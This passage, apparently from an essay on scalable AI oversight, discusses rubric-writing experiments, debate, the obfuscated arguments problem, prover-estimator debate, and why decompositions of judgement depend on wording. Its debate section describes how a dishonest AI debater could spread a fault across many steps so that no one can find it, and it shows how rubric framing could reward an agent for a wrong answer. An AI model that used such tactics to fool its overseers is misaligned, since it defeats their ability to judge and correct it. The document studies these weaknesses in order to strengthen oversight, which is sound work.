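Here $s$ is an attempt's rubric score and $\delta$ is the margin by which a success should outscore a failure. If $\delta$ is 0.2, a success scoring 0.7 and a failure scoring 0.6 give a penalty of 0.1. If the failure instead scores 0.9, the penalty is 0.4. A rubric that omits whatever separated the successes from the failures will tend to rank them badly and incur a penalty, even if no critic can identify what is missing.

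Lyu and colleagues used two text-based environments. In one, the agent crafted objects from recipes, and a program checked each subtask. In the other, copies of the agent coordinated on shared tasks, and an AI judge decided whether subtasks had succeeded. In both, the environment checked the final result. Training the rubric writing raised the success rate from 72.3% to 74.8% on crafting and from 51.1% to 60.3% on coordination.

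Without that training, rubrics were no better on coordination than a simple success-or-failure signal for each subtask, which gave 51.9%. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the method that signal came from. So the coordination gain came from learning to write better criteria, rather than from just having criteria.

The larger gain came in the environment where an AI judge supplied the subtask labels, so labels can be useful without being perfect, but they do have to carry information about success. Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a reward that requires no labels, given to rubrics that spread the scores of different attempts widely, and success on crafting fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A rubric can spread scores widely while ranking failures above successes.

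These experiments used one small model on artificial tasks whose final results were easy to verify. For much of the work that overseers find hardest to judge, no verified outcome is available in time. A second agent can still help by pointing out overlapping questions, unclear terms, or omissions that people recognise once told, but it can't show that the rubric ranks good work above bad. If both agents and the overseer overlook a slow side effect of a drug, they may all agree that a rubric without it is complete.

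Comparing rubric scores with people's verdicts on the whole output has the same limit. It can expose a quality that the rubric omits and people notice, but not a flaw that people consistently overlook. Even when outcomes are available, they reveal an omission only if it affects the outcome of an attempt that someone checks.

### Arguments whose faults nobody can find

Even a split that covers everything can fail. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. In AI debate, one system can support a claim with smaller claims, and its opponent challenges one of them as false. The debaters keep dividing the challenged claim until the judge can check a piece directly. This works only if the honest debater can find the false piece.

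A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, without revealing either factor. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that such a number *is* prime, because no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. The debater splits this range into a million sections and claims that each one contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but finding the false claim would mean factoring the number, which nobody can do in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either.

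In this case, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the argument, but most disputed questions have no such test. Without one, the honest debater can say only that some step must be false. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge must either reject long sound arguments along with the unsound ones or accept both. Rewarding arguments that survive criticism could therefore teach an agent to spread a fault across so many steps that nobody can locate it.

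Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability without having to identify which one is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false, but neither system knows which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the verdict treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is

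$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The argument no longer establishes its conclusion, even though the estimator has not found the flaw. To overturn this result, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are clearly wrong, and it lacks the information to do so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent.

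The main assumption is stability, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Without it, the estimator could also defeat a sound argument. If an argument has 100 true steps and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, each estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, but the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. To win, the prover would have to demonstrate these small errors, which is very hard.

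An argument is more stable when it doesn't need every piece. If a conclusion follows from any seven of ten independent findings, giving each finding a probability of 99% leaves the conclusion more than 99.999% likely. The stability assumption excludes long chains in which every link is necessary. It also makes it hard to support claims that nothing is wrong anywhere. A program with 1,000 parts has no security hole only if every part is safe, and lowering confidence in each part from 100% to 99.9% lowers confidence in the whole program to about 37%. The prover might find a more stable argument, for example that the program's design limits the damage from any single hole, but that argument supports a weaker claim.

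## Whether a decomposition can be neutral across problems

If some method of splitting judgements into questions favoured no verdict and no kind of problem, it would matter less who writes the questions. Whether such a method exists depends on what "neutral" means. A neutral method could be one whose answers preserve everything that might matter to any verdict, one whose verdict stays the same when somebody rewrites the questions in equivalent terms, or one that works equally well on every kind of problem.

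A split can be neutral in one of these ways but not the others. Much of the relevant theory comes from philosophers writing about scientific theories, similarity and committees. The examples about AI-written reports extend their arguments to a subject they did not discuss.

### Can a few answers preserve everything?

A short list of questions can leave out a lot. Suppose only four yes-or-no facts about a drug-trial report could matter: whether the researchers measured the outcome they had planned to, whether they reported everyone who dropped out, whether they compared the drug with the best existing treatment, and whether they tested it on the kind of patient who would take it. These facts allow $2^4 = 16$ different reports. A standard for approving reports has to pass or fail each of the 16, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible standards.

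An overseer who asks three yes-or-no questions can receive only eight different sets of answers, so the questions sort the 16 reports into at most eight groups. Every report in a group gets the same verdict because the combining rule uses only the answers. Each group either passes or fails, so the split can express at most $2^8 = 256$ of the 65,536 standards, whatever the combining rule.

Basing later questions on earlier answers doesn't raise this limit. The overseer might prepare seven questions: one first question, two possible second questions and four possible third questions. Each report still gets only three answers and ends up in one of eight groups. A different tree of questions may group the reports differently and so express different standards, but no single tree of this depth can express more than 256.

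A fourth question would remove the limit, since the overseer could then ask about each fact directly. In general, $k$ yes-or-no features allow $2^k$ cases and $2^{2^k}$ ways of giving each case a yes or a no, according to the pattern-recognition website 37steps. Twenty facts therefore allow about a million cases, and the number of possible standards for judging them has more than 315,000 digits, but 20 questions would still preserve all the information. The harder problem is that nobody has a complete list of the facts that could matter about a real report.

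The count also overstates the loss, because hardly any of the 65,536 standards make sense. One of them, for example, passes a report only if an odd number of the four facts are true. An overseer with a single standard only needs questions that separate the reports that should pass from those that should fail. If the overseer leaves out the question about existing treatments, someone who wants to know whether the drug has any effect loses nothing, but a doctor choosing between two drugs loses the fact that matters most.

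### The same forecast, counted two ways

Even a split that preserves everything can favour one verdict over another. The philosopher David Miller argued this in the 1970s while criticising attempts to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with weather forecasts.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. In those terms, a forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather contains one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather contains three. Now suppose we call weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The table shows the number of errors in each forecast when the weather is described using "hot" and the two new words.

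| | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Errors | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Errors in the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cold, rainy, windy | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No | No | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | No | No | Yes | 2 | Yes | No | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | No | No | No | 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The best forecast has become the worst, although neither the weather nor the forecasts have changed. The two vocabularies carry the same information, since anyone who knows the answers in one can work out the answers in the other. There is no purely logical reason to prefer "rainy" to "Minnesotan", even though "Minnesotan" looks more contrived. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

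Overseers who use a rubric with equal weights count errors in the same way, and the ranking can reverse even when all the questions are natural. Suppose a drug helps men, women and children. One overseer grades reports on whether they are right about each group separately. Another grades them on whether they are right about men, about whether women respond as men do, and about whether children do.

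Suppose a drug helps men, women and children. One AI agent reports that it helps women and children but not men, and a second reports that it helps nobody. One overseer asks whether the drug helps each group, and gives the first agent two marks out of three and the second agent none. Another overseer asks whether the drug helps men, whether women respond as men do, and whether children respond as men do. This overseer gives the first agent none, because it is wrong on all three questions, and the second agent two, because it correctly reports that all three groups respond alike. A doctor might ask the first set of questions to decide whom to treat, and the second to decide whether every patient can have the same advice. But an agent trained against the second set would get more reward for dismissing a useful drug than for being right about two groups out of three.

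The choice of terms affects only partial credit. An overseer who passes only reports that are right on every question will reach the same verdict with either set of questions.

Partial checks also become harder to interpret. Suppose a judge learns only that it is rainy, and has to compare a forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather with one of cold, dry and windy weather. In the ordinary terms, the rainy forecast must contain one error fewer, whatever else is true. In the new terms, it contains one error more if the weather is hot, rainy and windy. An overseer who spot-checks a few facts in two reports therefore can't tell which is closer to the truth until somebody has decided which terms to use.

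The encyclopedia describes two replies to Miller that remain viable. Some philosophers hold that certain terms "carve reality at the joints" and that others are artificial. David Armstrong took this view of properties and held that we need developed science to find out which are which.

The other reply is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. In the ordinary terms, hot, rainy and windy weather differs from cold, rainy and windy weather in only one respect, which makes them neighbours, but in the new terms their counterparts differ in all three. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what makes it that possibility, the two descriptions can't be equivalent, and the error counts don't conflict. The encyclopedia describes this reply as unsatisfying on its own, because forecasters who use different terms for the same weather could no longer compare their results.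 The reply would also be little use to two overseers who have to agree on whether to approve the same report.

### Asking every possible question

An overseer cannot avoid choosing terms by asking every possible question, as Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows. Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that, according to the theorem, any two different things share as many predicates (descriptions such as "is white") as any other two. If things are alike to the extent that they share predicates, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

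For example, three birds called Swan 1, Swan 2 and Duckling can form seven groups: three single birds, three pairs and the whole trio. Swan 1 and Swan 2 appear together in two of these groups, their own pair and the trio, and so do Swan 1 and Duckling. The group "swans" seems more important than the group "Swan 1 or Duckling", but counting groups doesn't take that into account.

The same thing happens to the 16 drug-trial reports. A yes-or-no question divides them into those that get a "yes" and those that get a "no". There are 65,536 ways to do this, so there are 65,536 possible questions, just as there were 65,536 standards. The ideal report, for which all four facts are true, shares its answers with any other given report on exactly half the questions, or 32,768. If an overseer scores reports by the share of answers that match the ideal report's, the ideal report gets 100% and every other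 report gets 50%, whether it has one fault or four. Adding questions can fill a gap in a rubric, but an overseer who uses every possible question can't tell small faults from large ones by their scores.

Quine (1969) drew a similar lesson from set theory. Any random combination of things forms a set, so any two things share any number of sets, and counting shared sets can't show which things are more alike. Counting shared properties could show this only if some combinations did not correspond to a property. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Both approaches require someone to decide what matters before counting.

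*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) discusses the theorem alongside Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that means, roughly, green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green, yet the two words support different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Watanabe treats both as examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language.

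### Which combining rules survive a rewording

The same difficulty arises when several people vote. In 1991, the German parliament debated whether to move from Bonn to Berlin. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) imagine a committee of three that must place both the parliament and the government in one of the two cities.

| Member | Parliament to Berlin? | Government to Berlin? | Both in the same city? |
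|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers to any two of these questions settle the third, and Cariani and colleagues consider each pair an equally good way to frame the decision. If the committee votes on the first two questions, both institutions move. If it votes on the parliament and on whether the two should share a city, only the parliament moves. If it votes on the government and on sharing a city, only the government moves. Each pair leads to the plan that a different member wanted, so whoever picks the pair determines which plan wins. The votes have the same pattern as in the discursive dilemma, but here the framing of the questions alone decides the outcome.

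Cariani and colleagues call a combining rule *translation invariant* if rewording the questions in equivalent terms never changes the group's verdict:

$$\tau(A(v_1, \dots, v_n)) = A(\tau(v_1), \dots, \tau(v_n))$$

Here $v_i$ is person $i$'s complete set of answers, $A$ is the combining rule, and $\tau$ translates a set of answers into the new terms. Translating the group's verdict must give the same result as translating everyone's answers and then combining them.

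They prove that very few rules pass this test. Suppose $n$ people judge at least $\log_2(n+2)$ separate yes-or-no questions, and the group has to reach a verdict on everything. The only translation-invariant rules then sort people into camps with identical answers and adopt one camp's answers in full. The choice of camp can depend on who belongs to which camp, but not on what the camps believe. Three questions are enough for the result to hold for up to six people, and seven for up to 126.

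One reasonable rule of this kind adopts the most common complete set of answers and settles ties in favour of the person who comes first on a list. It can't treat everyone alike, because somebody's place on the list has to break ties. Also, under any rule of this kind, unless one person always gets their way, someone can sometimes get a verdict they prefer by misreporting their views. Cariani and colleagues point out that a rule that depends on wording is no safer, since it lets people manipulate the choice of questions before the vote.

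If the group may remain undecided, it does not need to break ties. The committee could adopt the most popular complete set of answers, or keep all the tied sets if several are equally popular. This rule is translation invariant and treats everyone alike. In the Bonn and Berlin case it returns all three plans, so the committee learns that it has not agreed on one.

Even then, partial credit fails the test, because Cariani and colleagues prove that a measure of distance between sets of answers stays the same under every rewording only if it puts all different sets equally far apart. The distances were also equal when the rubric contained every possible question. Reinforcement learning requires rewarding some imperfect outputs more than others, so developers who give partial credit have to accept that the reward depends on the terms they chose.

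Another drawback for oversight is that rules based on camps need people who can answer every question, and decomposition is meant for cases where no one can.

People's preferences between rules for combining judgements may also depend on wording. Bonnefon ran two experiments in which the same participants saw sets of judgements framed positively and negatively. The framing could reverse which rule they preferred, which led to large swings in the collective verdict they endorsed. An overseer might therefore choose one rule when the sub-judgements are about whether an AI system is safe, and another when the same sub-judgements are framed as being about whether it is dangerous.

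### Problems that resist division

A split could also be neutral by working equally well on every kind of problem. Many splits do, in a very weak sense. Suppose three questions sort the 16 drug-trial reports into eight pairs. For each pair, half of all possible standards pass one report and fail the other, and under those standards the overseer must get one of the two wrong. Averaged over all possible standards, the overseer gets four of the 16 verdicts wrong, whichever pairs the questions produce. One split can therefore be better than another only because some standards matter more than others.

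Real problems are not a random sample of possible ones, and splitting doesn't suit them equally. In the experiments with human judges, splitting helped on some searches for facts but hurt badly on chemistry questions and deception transcripts. Crowdsourcing, in which people post jobs online for strangers to do, provides evidence about producing work rather than judging it. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reports that about 30% of crowdworkers' outputs are low quality. Researchers responded with workflows that divide a job into a series of very small tasks.

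Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that these workflows constrain complex work. Bernstein (2017) said in a presentation that the feature that gives crowdsourcing its power also prevents it from achieving complex and open-ended results. He proposed organising crowds less like algorithms and more like organisations. He said that temporary "flash organizations" had completed open-ended projects, such as product design, that crowdsourcing previously could not. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because judging a finished design may be easier to divide than producing one.

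Some critics of factored cognition argue that certain problems cannot be divided, at least not in any way people can find. They accept that production lines and competitive markets divide some work well. But a recursive method must also divide each sub-problem in turn, and a single failure can spoil the result.

Defenders reply that companies regularly achieve things no employee could achieve alone, despite losing time to bureaucracy. This is good evidence that a lot of difficult work can be divided. It is weaker evidence for factored cognition, because colleagues can talk to each other, build shared knowledge over years and change the plan when it stops making sense.

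A related objection is that finding the right questions may take most of the effort. Someone investigating a fall in a company's sales might first ask about prices, learn that sales fell in only one region, and then ask about a new competitor there. The last question would not have occurred to them at the start. A helper with 15 minutes can go through few such rounds, and has to write down everything it learns for people who don't know the background.

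Ought, which proposed the 15-minute limit, recognised this difficulty. Its example was a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook, where a reader would already have solved many simpler problems and built up the necessary concepts. Part of its answer was to divide the work of choosing a split as well, by having helpers first work on the question "What approach should we take?" It also planned for much larger trees of questions than a group of volunteers could answer, with software that reuses earlier answers and learns to imitate the contributors. Experiments with a few dozen people are therefore weak evidence about whether the larger version would work, and a failed one would not refute the idea.

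Some of these objections apply less to judging an argument than to finding one. An AI agent that has produced an argument may already know how its parts fit together, so it can propose the split, and the judge may need to understand only the part in dispute. For example, an advanced proof might depend on the claim that $x^2 + x + 1$ is positive for every real number $x$. A judge who can't follow the rest can still check this claim with school algebra:

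$$x^2 + x + 1 = \left(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}$$

This reply is most convincing for mathematics, where an overseer can check a step without knowing its purpose. It is less convincing for judging the tone of a film review. It also assumes that somebody can locate the faulty step, which an obfuscated argument makes impossible.

### Partial answers

One answer is to use terms that we have good reason to prefer. "Rainy" is a better term than "Minnesotan" because rain has effects of its own, such as wet streets, whatever the temperature. If only a few vocabularies meet this standard, the verdict needs to stay the same only across those few. This partly achieves neutrality under rewording, but it doesn't recover missing facts or help with problems that are hard to divide. Sometimes more than one vocabulary will also meet the standard. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to think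 every decision has a most basic formulation, and both sets of questions about men, women and children concern real medical facts.

Stating a purpose can settle cases like that one. If the report is for a doctor deciding whom to treat, the overseer should ask about each group directly. A stated purpose also makes it realistic for a split to preserve everything relevant. Three yes-or-no questions can't express every standard for the 16 reports, but they can express any three, with one question for each standard. The judge still has to be able to answer those questions. A developer can also test a split on a defined class of problems, and the experiments give little reason to hope for generality beyond that. The developer would have to repeat the test before using the split on other work, for example if it was tested on short summaries and will be used on research papers.

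Cariani and colleagues similarly suggest that voting should apply a translation-invariant rule only to the propositions relevant to the decision. The verdict would then not change with rewording within that set. They leave open how to decide which propositions are relevant.

Overseers can also run several splits and report how far the verdicts differ. This reveals when the verdict depends on the wording, though it doesn't make any of the splits neutral. An overseer who used both sets of questions about the drug would find that each agent scored either 67% or 0%, and would know not to rely on either figure. The same comparison would have warned readers about the medical replies whose scores depended heavily on the split. The voting rule that keeps every tied plan is similar, since it also reports disagreement.

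But training usually needs a single number. The encyclopedia's discussion of Miller suggests that if we can say how likely each vocabulary is to be the right one, we can weight the results by those probabilities. An overseer who was 75% confident in the direct questions about each group would give the first agent 50% and the second agent 17%. Someone still has to choose the probabilities and the list of splits. A stricter overseer could approve only work that passes under every split, but sound work would fail more often, as it does when every step of an argument must pass.

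Using several splits can also help preserve what matters, because one may cover a fact that another leaves out. This doesn't help if they all leave out the same fact, which is likely when the same AI model writes all of them.

Finally, the overseer can keep a holistic question as a check. Someone who reads the whole output may notice a fact that none of the narrower questions covers. The results on the deception transcripts suggest that a holistic question can also help with problems that are hard to divide. But overseers split judgements because they don't fully trust a verdict on the whole. When the holistic verdict disagrees with the one combined from the parts, the overseer shouldn't automatically accept either, and should look for the question whose answer would explain the difference.

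The wording of a holistic question can also affect the verdict. Asking some judges whether an output is acceptable and others whether it is unacceptable would at least show whether this is happening.
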